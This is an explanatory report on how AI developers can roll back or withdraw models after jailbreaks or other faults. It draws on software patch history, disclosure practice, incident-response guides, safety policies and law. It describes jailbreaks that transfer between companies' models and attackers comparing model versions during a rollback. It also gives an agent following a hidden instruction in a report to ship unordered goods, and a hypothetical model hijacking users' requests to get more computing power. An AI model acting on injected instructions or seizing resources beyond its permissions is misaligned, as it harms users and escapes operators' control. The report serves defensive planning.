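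Microsoft limits the rollback system to fixes unrelated to security. According to its guidance for administrators, undoing one of these fixes does not create a potential vulnerability. Undoing a security fix would restore the vulnerable code, and by then attackers could have learned the exact flaw by studying the patch.

An AI developer that returns to an older model may fix one vulnerability but reopen several that are already well known. Since the older version's release, people may have found and shared many jailbreaks for it that the developer fixed only in later versions. The developer also can't reverse a single change inside a model's weights the way Microsoft can reverse a single change in Windows. It can turn one prompt or filter on or off, but if the fault is in the weights, it has to replace all of them.

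Older versions may also not receive later fixes. In October 2026, the developers of PHP, a programming language that runs many websites, fixed a severe flaw called PHP2Shell. According to OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026), the flaw affected versions as far back as 5.4. The developers released new versions for the 8.2 to 8.5 series, and source-code fixes were available for three older series, going back to 7.4. A site that had returned to version 7.3 to avoid another bug would have had no listed fix. AI developers similarly put most of their effort into safeguards for their newest models. Anthropic, for example, gave Fable 5's classifiers a much wider safety margin than those of any earlier model.

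Weaker safeguards are acceptable on a less capable model. Opus 4.8, for example, needs less protection than Fable 5 because it can do less damage. An older model becomes a dangerous fallback if it is nearly as capable as the new one but clearly less protected, which may happen when the two are released only a few months apart.

A developer can reduce the risk by keeping its newest classifiers in place when it restores the older weights. This creates a new version of the system, and the classifiers' designers may have tuned them to the newer model's style of answering, so the developer should test the combination in advance. It could keep a collection of every jailbreak it has fixed and run them all against each possible fallback before every launch. In an emergency, it would then know which vulnerabilities a rollback would reopen and could compare them with the one it wants to close.

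### The 2008 DNS fix

A company can keep a flaw in its own product quiet until its fix is ready, but when a flaw affects many companies' products, the first to publish a fix may expose the other companies' customers to attack. Coordinated disclosure is meant to prevent this, and two famous cases show how well it works.

The Domain Name System, or DNS, translates website names into the numerical addresses that computers use. In early 2008, security researcher Dan Kaminsky found a flaw in its design that let attackers send people to a fake site when they typed in a real address. The flaw affected products from many companies. Kaminsky told a small group of experts, and 16 of them met at Microsoft's headquarters on March 31. On July 8, Microsoft, Cisco and other vendors released their patches together.

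Kaminsky asked other researchers not to speculate about the details until a conference on August 6, which would have given network operators about a month to install the patches. The vendors had chosen a general fix that made DNS answers much harder to forge, so the patches did not point directly to the flaw. The details stayed secret for only 13 days. On July 21, a researcher who had not been told them guessed them publicly. A security company then accidentally published a post confirming the guess, and attack tools were available within days.

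The secrecy had given operators some time, but many had not used it. In the first days after the patches, 86% of the people who checked their DNS server on Kaminsky's website had a vulnerable one. By July 24 this was down to 52%. These visitors were not a representative sample, but a large share of servers were probably still open to attack when the details came out.

The synchronized release also caused problems for many users of ZoneAlarm, a popular firewall, who lost internet access because Microsoft's patch conflicted with it. A staged release would probably have exposed this conflict sooner and affected fewer people, but it would have given attackers patches to study while most machines were still unpatched.

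### Spectre and Meltdown

Spectre and Meltdown were flaws in processor design that let one program read another's secrets. Researchers at Google reported Spectre to Intel, AMD and Arm on June 1, 2017, and the companies eventually agreed to publish on January 9, 2018. They had to prepare changes to processors, operating systems, browsers and cloud services, so many people learned of the problem.

Work on the fix revealed the flaws before anyone had installed it, and they became public six days early. Programmers develop Linux, the operating system on most cloud servers, in public, and outsiders noticed that they were rushing through a major change without fully explaining it. The Register published a story on January 2, and the companies disclosed the flaws the next day.

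Microsoft's cloud business, Azure, had been updating its machines in stages and letting customers choose when to restart theirs. When news of the flaw broke on January 3, Azure abandoned the schedule and began restarting the remaining machines that afternoon. This was a sensible way to combine the two approaches, because Azure moved gradually while the flaw was secret and had a plan to finish at once when it became public. An AI developer could prepare the same plan for a staged rollback and move all remaining users at once if the fault is described publicly.

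Releasing fixes quickly caused problems here too. Some computers restarted unexpectedly after receiving Intel's first fix for one form of Spectre, and on January 22 Intel told customers to stop installing it. Microsoft then released an update that switched the protection off. This knowingly reopened a security hole, which Known Issue Rollback is designed never to do. Microsoft knew of no attacks that used this form of Spectre, but the restarts were already causing some people to lose data. An AI developer could reasonably switch off an emergency filter for the same reason, if the filter did more damage than a jailbreak that nobody seemed to be using.

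The companies had also left many people out of the early disclosure. Intel did not tell the US government's computer emergency team before the news became public, and smaller cloud companies had to start work afterward. Keeping the group small had reduced the risk of a leak, but those outside it had no fix ready when the news leaked.

The PHP2Shell flaw leaked before its fix came out on October 21, 2026. OffSeq, a security company that runs decoy servers to attract attackers, recorded the first suspicious request about 16 hours before the fix. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the earliest attempts to October 17 and reports mass activity soon after the fix was released. But OffSeq's decoys received requests from only nine addresses in 48 hours, and SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* gave a calmer account.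 Decoys record attempts, so neither account shows how many real websites attackers broke into.

### A flaw in several developers' models

AI companies may need this kind of coordination because jailbreaks can work on more than one company's models. In 2023, Andy Zou and colleagues showed that nonsense text they had designed to defeat the safeguards of open-weight models also worked on ChatGPT and other commercial chatbots. They told the companies before publishing. If one company had withdrawn its model and explained why, it would have given attackers a method that worked on the others.

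Suppose a researcher finds a jailbreak that works on models from four companies. If the companies fix it on four different days, attackers can notice the first change and try similar prompts on the other three. The companies could instead prepare their fixes in private and activate them within the same hour. Each could still choose its own method, such as a filter or a rollback to a model without the flaw.

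A secret is more likely to leak the longer it is kept and the more organizations know it. Suppose each organization that knows the secret has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaking it on any given day. With 10 organizations and 30 days, the chance of a leak is about 3%. With 100 organizations and 200 days, it is about 86%. AI companies can often write a filter in days, which gives them an advantage over processor makers. They should use that speed to shorten the period of secrecy, and each should have its fix ready to activate early in case the news leaks.

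If people are already using the jailbreak to do serious harm, a company has to protect its users without waiting for the agreed date, even if its action gives others a clue about the jailbreak. It can limit that risk by warning the other companies first and by choosing a fix that reveals little, as the DNS vendors did. A filter on a whole subject reveals less than one that blocks a particular phrase, but it also blocks more harmless requests. The companies can use the broader filter for a few days and narrow it once they all have a permanent fix.

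This arrangement works poorly for open-weight models because people can keep using old copies after the agreed date. Publishing the details would permanently expose all those copies. If the flaw is severe, the companies might withhold the details indefinitely and publish only a general description.

Shayne Longpre and colleagues (2025), in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, found that practices for reporting AI flaws lag far behind those in software security. They proposed a standard form for flaw reports and rules of conduct for the researchers who submit them. They also asked AI companies to run disclosure programs that cover a broad range of flaws and legally protect people who test models in good faith. They called for shared infrastructure to send each report to every organization the flaw might affect, which they argued was urgent because jailbreaks can transfer between companies'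 models.

A standard report form would help with a rollback. If it identifies the exact model version and includes the prompts that reveal the fault, engineers can test the fallback model with them within minutes. If someone reports only that "the chatbot" gave a dangerous answer, engineers have to find out which version that person was using. In June 2026 Anthropic announced a program on HackerOne, a website where researchers report security flaws to companies, for possible jailbreaks of Fable 5 that involve hacking. The program is much narrower than what Longpre and colleagues wanted, since it excludes other dangerous subjects and faults such as sycophancy.

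### A severity scale for jailbreaks

The severity scale that Anthropic is drafting with other companies grew out of the dispute over Fable 5. The version of June 30, 2026 scores each jailbreak on four criteria:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond tools that are already widely available, including weaker AI models.
- Breadth is the number of different harmful tasks for which the same technique works.
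- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill a person needs to turn the jailbreak into an attack. One that works on the first try scores high.
- Discoverability is how easily someone can obtain the technique. One that is already online scores high.

Anthropic presented this draft as work in progress and expected it to change as partners responded. The draft lists the criteria but has no numerical scale, weights or deadlines. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one someone is using to devastate a power grid, Anthropic promises to begin deploying "preliminary mitigations" as soon as it confirms the severity, but does not mention a rollback or shutdown. It is also creating a team to monitor reports around the clock, which should help it confirm severity sooner.

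A single total score could not set the speed of a rollback, because very different jailbreaks can get the same total. Suppose a company scores each criterion from 1 to 5 and takes the average. The technique in Amazon's report would get 1 for capability gain, since older models could do the same things, and 1 for breadth if Anthropic was right that it was narrow. It would get perhaps 5 for ease and, after the public description in June, 5 for discoverability. The average is 3. A jailbreak that unlocks everything the model knows about attacking power grids, but needs weeks of expert effort and is known to one trustworthy researcher, would score 5, 5, 1 and 1, which also averages 3. Multiplying the scores doesn't help, because both products are 25.

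These two jailbreaks need different responses. The first hardly justifies interrupting anyone's work. The second justifies a complete withdrawal if a filter can't stop it, but the developer has time to prepare one properly. As Anthropic notes, its first two criteria describe what an attacker gains, and the other two describe how soon the jailbreak could become a real problem. A developer could score the pairs separately and use both to choose its response:

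| | Hard to use and little known | Easy to use or widely known |
|---|---|---|
| Small gain for attackers | Fix it in a routine update | Add a filter and keep the model running |
| Large gain for attackers | Prepare quietly, then switch every platform at once | Block the ability or shut down the model immediately, even if some users lose service |

A slow staged rollback, which is not among these responses, suits faults without an attacker, such as sycophancy or poor medical advice. Anthropic's scale does not cover those faults, and discoverability means little when users run into a fault without looking for it. A developer would need to estimate how many people such a fault harms and how badly, as in the earlier worked example.

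With enough data, developers could also use the scale to estimate the numbers in that example, which assumed a 1% chance each day that someone would use a reachable jailbreak to do damage equal to 10,000 ordinary serious harms. Ease and discoverability affect the chance, while capability gain and breadth affect the damage. If the jailbreak is little known and the daily chance is 0.1%, a 24-hour staged rollback causes 35 more expected harms than an instantaneous one, and the break-even is about 68,000 lost sessions per harm. If the jailbreak is widely available online and the daily chance is 10%, the staged rollback causes 1,025 more expected harms, and the break-even drops to about 2,300. Nobody yet has the data to connect a score with a probability, so developers would be guessing at both.

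Discoverability can change within an hour, and a staged rollback may itself increase it by drawing attention to the fault. The developer should therefore reassess discoverability at each step, and finish the rollback immediately if the technique becomes public.

A developer has to try the harmful tasks on weaker models to score capability gain properly, and this also shows whether its fallback model has the same fault. The scale leaves out some facts that affect timing, such as how many users the fallback can serve and how long each partner cloud needs to switch, so two companies could agree on a jailbreak's severity and still have good reason to withdraw their models at different speeds.

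### Why the gap is shorter for a served model

Most of the patch gap exists because somebody other than the developer has to install the patch, which is not true of a model the developer serves. When the developer changes that model, the user does nothing, and the next request goes to a different version. Frei (2009) studied a milder form of this difference by comparing the update systems of four web browsers. Opera made users reinstall the whole program, while Chrome updated itself silently, though even that is harder than changing a served model.

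The difference is large even though the figures below measure different things:

| Change | Time | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| Patches for flaws under attack, as measured by Moody's | Median of 87 days | Each organization |
| Firefox fixes, from public code to release | Median of 19 days | Mozilla, before users restart the browser |
| Windows Autopatch, until a forced restart | 11 days | Microsoft and each organization |
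| Rollback of GPT-4o in April 2025 | About a day | OpenAI |
| Shutdown of Fable 5, from order to logged loss of access | Under 5 hours | Anthropic and its partners |

The time-to-exploit figures therefore don't translate directly into a danger for AI users. An attacker who needs a week to exploit a patched flaw can still find many unpatched computers, but would find no running instances of a faulty model that its developer had withdrawn in a day. The developer can also end the danger completely by rolling back the last instance, whereas some old computers never receive a patch. This is a strong reason to finish a rollback quickly, since an AI developer that acts at once gets nearly the full benefit, while a software company that releases its patch to everybody at once still has to wait for users to install it.

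Attackers also learn less from a rollback than from a patch. A patch gives them two copies of a program to compare, but a served model's weights and filters stay on the developer's machines, and outsiders see only the answers. During a staged rollback, attackers could send the same questions to both versions and compare the answers, but they would have to guess what to ask, and the versions would differ in many harmless ways. Brumley's argument is therefore weaker for an AI model whose developer says little about the fault. It is stronger if the developer publishes a detailed explanation on the first day of a three-day rollback. It is also stronger if the rollback replaces only a filter, because nearly every difference in the answers is then a clue to the fault.

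The developer controls only part of the patch gap. Partner clouds may follow their own release schedules. If the developer leaves the old version available, customers who request it by a specific model ID must change their programs to get the fix. A coding assistant on a customer's computer still needs an ordinary software update. If 99% of users have moved but one cloud still serves the faulty version, attackers can use that cloud, so the patch gap lasts until it updates.

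How quickly an attacker could identify a fault from a rollback is an open question, but a developer could test it fairly easily. During a practice rollback, it could give testers access to both versions without telling them what was wrong, and time how long they took to find the fault. It could then repeat the test with testers using the AI tools that attackers use to study patches. If the testers usually needed a week, attackers would learn little from a rollback lasting a few hours. If they needed 20 minutes, even a one-hour trial on the first 5% of users might be too long if the fault were a dangerous jailbreak.

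## What laws, company policies and response plans require

A developer that finds a dangerous fault in a deployed model may have a legal duty to deal with it, and has often published a safety policy that also applies. These laws and policies contain little about how to carry out a rollback. Legislators have set deadlines for reporting incidents, some as short as 24 hours, but have mostly let developers decide how quickly to withdraw a model and what to give users in its place.

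### Laws in Europe and the United States

The European Union's AI Act has separate rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Under Article 20, a company with reason to believe that its high-risk system violates the Act must "immediately" take steps to correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. A staged rollback could probably satisfy this rule, because a company that starts moving users within the hour has acted immediately, even if it needs a day to finish. This duty was due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2, 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it to December 2, 2027 at the latest.

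This duty often falls on a company that built a product on the model rather than the company that trained it. If a software company builds a hiring tool on Claude, for example, it has to decide whether a fault in Claude puts the tool in breach. A fault in one popular model could therefore oblige hundreds of companies to act, each on its own schedule, and all of them would need the model's developer to tell them what had gone wrong.

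Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission ask the developer of a general-purpose model to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers that don't comply. Before making such a request, it can open a "structured dialogue" and make any commitments the developer offers legally binding. A developer could use the dialogue to propose a staged timetable, but that is unlikely to help when the decision has to be made in hours.

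Developers can show that they comply with the Act by signing the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Signatories agree to restrict, withdraw or recall a model if necessary to keep its risks acceptable. The Code sets no deadline for doing so, but it and two American states set deadlines for reporting serious incidents.

| Rule | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for serious harm to someone's health |
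| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on January 1, 2027 | 72 hours |

OpenAI rolled back GPT-4o in about a day, so a developer could finish withdrawing a model before most of these reports are due. Officials who might have warned hospitals or power companies would then learn of the withdrawal from the news. A developer that expects its rollback to disrupt essential services should call those officials before it begins, even if the law allows more time.

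SB 53, in force since January 2026, also requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework (quoted in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, 2025). The framework must cover how the developer sets thresholds for catastrophic risk and responds to critical safety incidents. A company that promised in its framework to withdraw a dangerous model within six hours would be legally bound to do so, which makes the promise more credible but also gives the company's lawyers a reason to keep it vague.

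An earlier California bill, SB 1047, came closest to regulating the rollback itself. It would have required developers to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown" of the models they controlled, and to describe in advance when they would do so. They would also have had to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure. The governor vetoed the bill in September 2024, and SB 53 contains neither requirement. SB 1047 did not explain how to weigh a fast shutdown against the disruption, so a developer would still have needed a calculation like the one in the earlier worked example.

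### Orders that take effect at once

The June 2026 order that led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. The law firm Mishcon de Reya points out in *Who pulls the plug* (2026) that the order provided no transition period. A developer that receives such an order can't withdraw the model more slowly to preserve continuity, so it can only prepare in advance, for example by keeping its fallback model running with spare capacity.

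Customers may also have to cut off their own access to a suspended model. US export law can treat giving a foreigner in the United States access to controlled technology as an export, so a company might itself break the law if its software kept sending foreign employees' requests to the model. Greenberg Traurig advises companies to search for indirect connections to the model, including aliases and automatic fallback settings, and to record when they cut off access and which substitute they used.

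It also warns customers not to assume that they can use the substitute immediately. Their contracts, data-handling rules or industry regulations may require them to review a new model first. A bank could have Opus 4.8 available within seconds of losing Fable 5 and still have to wait days for its compliance staff to approve it. Customers can avoid the delay by getting a second model approved in advance. They probably can't count on compensation, since most contracts let AI providers suspend service to comply with regulations, according to Mishcon de Reya.

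A US executive order, also from June 2026, called for a voluntary framework under which the government could examine the most capable models up to 30 days before release. These examinations might catch some faults, but they don't help a developer that discovers one after release.

### Company safety policies

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compared the safety policies of 12 companies as they stood in December 2025. Nine included conditions for halting deployment plans. Those of Magic, Cohere and NVIDIA did not, though Magic and NVIDIA had conditions for halting development. Companies revise these policies often, so the details may have changed since.

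Most of the commitments concern launches. METR defines a condition for halting deployment as a promise to stop if a dangerous ability emerges before the company has adequate safeguards for it. OpenAI, for instance, said it would not deploy a model with "High" capability until it had sufficiently reduced the associated risks. If someone finds a jailbreak a month after a model passes this test, OpenAI should, by the same logic, repair the safeguards or withdraw the model, but the commitment includes no deadline for doing so and no plan for what users would get instead.

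Anthropic and xAI had more specific plans for a model already in use. The table compares them with three other policies.

| Policy | Trigger | Response | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 | The model needs stronger safeguards than Anthropic can put in place | Interim measures first, then withdrawal if those are not enough | A model below the capability threshold |
| xAI | Running the system would materially and unjustifiably raise the chance of a catastrophe | Temporary full shutdown until xAI has a narrower remedy | None named |
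| OpenAI, version 2 | The model reaches "High" capability | No deployment without sufficient safeguards | None named |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | The model reaches a "Critical Capability Level" | Mitigation of the risk | None named |
| Meta | The model reaches the critical risk threshold and Meta cannot mitigate the risk | Meta stops development | None named |

None of the five company policies set a deadline in hours or days for withdrawing a model already in use. Only Anthropic's named a kind of fallback. Its interim measures included sending requests on one dangerous subject to a weaker model, as Fable 5's classifiers later did. xAI's approach was to shut down the whole system first and narrow the restriction later. This order is better when nobody yet understands the fault, but it interrupts more people's work.

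The triggers would also have missed nearly every fault that has led developers to roll back a model. All five policies cover help with hacking and with biological or chemical weapons, and some also cover AI systems that speed up AI research or escape human control. GPT-4o's flattery and Grok's praise of Hitler involved none of these. Google DeepMind's policy covers harmful manipulation, which is closer to sycophancy, and Cohere's covers outputs such as insecure code. Sycophancy affects far more people than bioweapons advice, so a developer needs a written plan for it too, even if the right response is slower.

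### Keeping some customers on, or nobody

O'Brien and colleagues divide the response to a dangerous model into four stages: preparation, monitoring, execution and recovery. The speed of a rollback depends heavily on preparation. The developer decides what evidence will trigger a restriction and who can order it. It helps customers in critical industries arrange a fallback, which might be an older model, ordinary software or human staff. It reserves the right in its contracts to restrict the model, and exempts those restrictions from any uptime guarantee, which could otherwise push it to restore a dangerous model too soon. Partners that hold copies of the weights have to agree to follow the developer's decisions.

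Two of the invented cases that illustrate the process lead to opposite decisions about exemptions. In one, a company raises the number of prompts that customers can send each hour, which makes autonomous agents much more useful. Journalists then find that people are using such agents to destabilize a small country's government, while other agents are stealing secrets about computer chips. The company brings back the old limit for everyone except customers it had already approved as safety-critical, such as emergency services that use the model for a narrow purpose. It spends several months identifying the attackers and improving its tracking, then lifts the limit again.

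In the other case, someone leaks the weights of one company's powerful model, and people use it to write prompts that defeat a rival's filters. The rival's model starts giving out dangerous information, including a process for making airborne rabies. The rival considers keeping approved customers and safety testers on its model, but decides that attackers could use the leaked model to break into those users' accounts. It removes everyone at once and helps safety-critical customers switch to weaker systems or human operators first.

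The difference between the two decisions is easier to justify by the kind of harm than by how much the customers need the model. The agents in the first case did damage by working on a large scale, so exempting a few customers with narrow uses added little risk. In the second case, an attacker could have obtained the rabies instructions through a single hijacked account. Whether a developer can safely withdraw a model in stages depends on the same distinction between diffuse harm and a determined attacker.

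In another of their examples, someone uses a model to design a dangerous new pathogen. The developer calls an emergency meeting, keeps only safety-critical customers on the model, and returns everyone else to the previous generation until it has fixed the fault. Exempting some customers carries the same risk of stolen accounts, but the developer could also block the subject of pathogens for them, since an electricity company doesn't need advice on it.

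### Who can stop a model at 5 a.m.

A plan for a fast shutdown fails if nobody who can approve it is available. In a third case from O'Brien and colleagues, a model starts hijacking other users' requests between 1 and 2 a.m. to get more computing power. The night security team finishes its analysis by 5 a.m. and shuts the model down without waiting for the chief executive, as its written instructions allow. The company refuses to bring back any earlier model until it knows whether that model would behave the same way.

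The case also shows how easily a company can set an automatic trigger badly. A temporary shutdown begins when users mark 3% of responses as unsatisfactory. At first about 15% of requests get irrelevant answers, but people see only a tenth of those because the rest go straight into other software. Even if everyone who sees one complains, complaints reach only 1.5% of responses. They would reach 3% an hour later, when about 30% of requests are failing. The trigger would probably work much sooner if the company measured complaints as a share of only the answers people see. A developer should test its triggers on simulated faults, especially if most of its traffic comes from agents that don't report bad answers.

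The *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), gives a sample division of authority. An incident commander is accountable for taking a model offline, engineers do the work, lawyers advise, and communications staff are kept informed. This is sensible as long as the commander can act without waiting for the lawyers. Toyota shares authority more widely by letting any worker on its factory lines stop production, and O'Brien and colleagues suggest that AI companies consider something similar. A false alarm at a company with 500 million users would be expensive, so night staff might start with the power to block one feature or switch to a fallback model, with a complete shutdown reserved for the most severe faults.

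### Quick containment and gradual recovery

CoSAI recommends containing an incident by disabling tools, restricting risky features or returning to the previous model. It doesn't set a time limit or recommend stages for containment, but it advises restoring service gradually afterward, with checks and management approval along the way. Leaving the gradual steps until recovery makes sense because delay is most dangerous before the fault is contained.

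CoSAI advises investigators to make forensic copies, including copies of the weights and any connected databases, before they contain an incident, which could slow containment. Microsoft's guidance on AI incidents puts containment before investigation. A developer that serves its own model can usually contain the incident quickly and still preserve evidence, because removing a version from service doesn't erase it. The developer can stop sending users to the faulty version and keep an isolated instance for study. Conversations and agents' memories are easier to lose, so the developer should log them continuously instead of trying to copy them during an emergency.

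The *AI-IRS Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026), from Japan's AI Safety Institute, gives more weight to continuity. It warns that organizations that can't trace a fault may resort to "excessive system-wide suspension". It rates AI systems by how well operators can observe them and how precisely operators can control them.

One of its examples involves an AI agent that plans a company's production. The agent reads a report containing a hidden malicious instruction and tries to ship goods that nobody ordered. In the bad version, staff notice only after the shipment has left, can't find the cause, and go back to doing the work by hand. In the good version, monitoring software spots the instruction and blocks that shipment while the agent's other work continues.

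This goal is right for companies that use agents, which are the guide's main audience. It applies less well to the developer of a model with a fault in its weights, because the fault could appear in any task. The AI Safety Institute also proposes using AI to judge how far an incident extends and contain it automatically. That could save hours, but a system built on the faulty model, or a closely related one, might miss the behavior it was supposed to contain.

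### The cost of withdrawing alone

A developer that withdraws its model bears most of the losses, while much of the benefit goes to other people. O'Brien and colleagues list lost revenue, damage to the developer's reputation when customers' products break, and lawsuits if its contracts don't clearly allow the withdrawal. Customers may also switch permanently to a competitor, so the withdrawal could end up benefiting a less careful company.

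Withdrawing a model may also reduce harm less than the developer expects. Suppose two companies with equal numbers of users have models with the same fault, and one withdraws its model. If its users wait for the model to return, total harm from ordinary use falls by half. If 40% of them switch to the other company, it falls by only 30%. Attackers have more reason to switch than other users, so the withdrawal might do almost nothing to stop attacks using a jailbreak that works on both models.

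O'Brien and colleagues suggest that AI companies could pool part of their losses from necessary withdrawals, as shipowners do through mutual insurance clubs. The pool would need strict rules, because a company whose losses were fully covered would have less reason to test its models carefully before release.

Another is for companies to stop together. Alaga and Schuett (2023), in *Coordinated pausing*, propose that when one company's model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, that company and its competitors all pause work on similar models. They would also restrict access to similar models already in use. Work would resume only after the companies had studied the problem and met a safety threshold. The plan comes in four versions:

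- Each company decides for itself, under public pressure.
- The companies sign an agreement with penalties for breaking it.
- They all hire the same outside auditor, which tests their models and tells the others when one fails.
- The law requires them to test and pause, and a regulator enforces it.

Alaga and Schuett find the shared auditor especially promising for the near term and think the law should eventually require pauses. They acknowledge that a company could pay the penalty instead of pausing, or that a market leader might trigger a false alarm to hold back its rivals. They leave open how similar two models have to be for a failure in one to affect the other.

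Whether a pause covers models already in use matters a great deal. If every company restricted its best models on the same day, customers who had paid for a second provider as a backup would lose both. Shutting down most of the industry at once would also carry a far greater risk of overloading whatever remained. A pause limited to new training and new releases would avoid these problems. If the pause also covered deployed models, the companies would need to keep weaker models running and agree beforehand which services got priority.

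### Antitrust law

Competition law may prevent companies from making such an agreement. United States courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing their benefits against their harms, but they treat a few kinds as automatically illegal, including agreements to limit output. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, argues that a formal pause could be automatically illegal because competitors would be agreeing not to develop or release products. A company that pauses on its own does not break this rule. The shared auditor falls between these two cases, because one company's failed test would still restrict another company's products.

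Safety may not be an accepted defense to an antitrust claim. The Supreme Court has rejected an engineering association's argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic where the risk is catastrophic, but few companies will want to face years of litigation and possible triple damages to find out. A law requiring developers to stop at a specified danger level would largely remove the problem, because developers who stop to comply with it would not be conspiring.

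AI companies that coordinate a slowdown risk being sued. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Scripps News, 2026) reports that a September 2026 lawsuit accused the four companies of coordinating to slow AI development, possibly harming paying subscribers. AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for an antitrust exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", or an attempt to keep out competitors, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson has also questioned the sincerity of companies that want both more safety regulation and an antitrust exemption.

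Most of the antitrust experts surveyed for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption but wanted clearer guidance from the government. One noted that industries have a long history of using safety to justify anticompetitive standards. The lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law already allows more joint safety work than the debate suggests.

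These disputes are mainly about slowing development, which could keep better products off the market for months. Repairing a shared jailbreak is a much smaller restriction. If companies exchange only the technical details, agree on when to publish them, and each decide separately whether to filter, roll back or shut down, the arrangement looks more like the coordinated disclosure that software companies have practiced for years. An agreement that all of them will withdraw their models is legally riskier, even if it lasts only a day. Companies can ask the Justice Department to review a planned arrangement and say whether it would object. They would need to ask well before an emergency, since a jailbreak could keep spreading while they wait for an answer.
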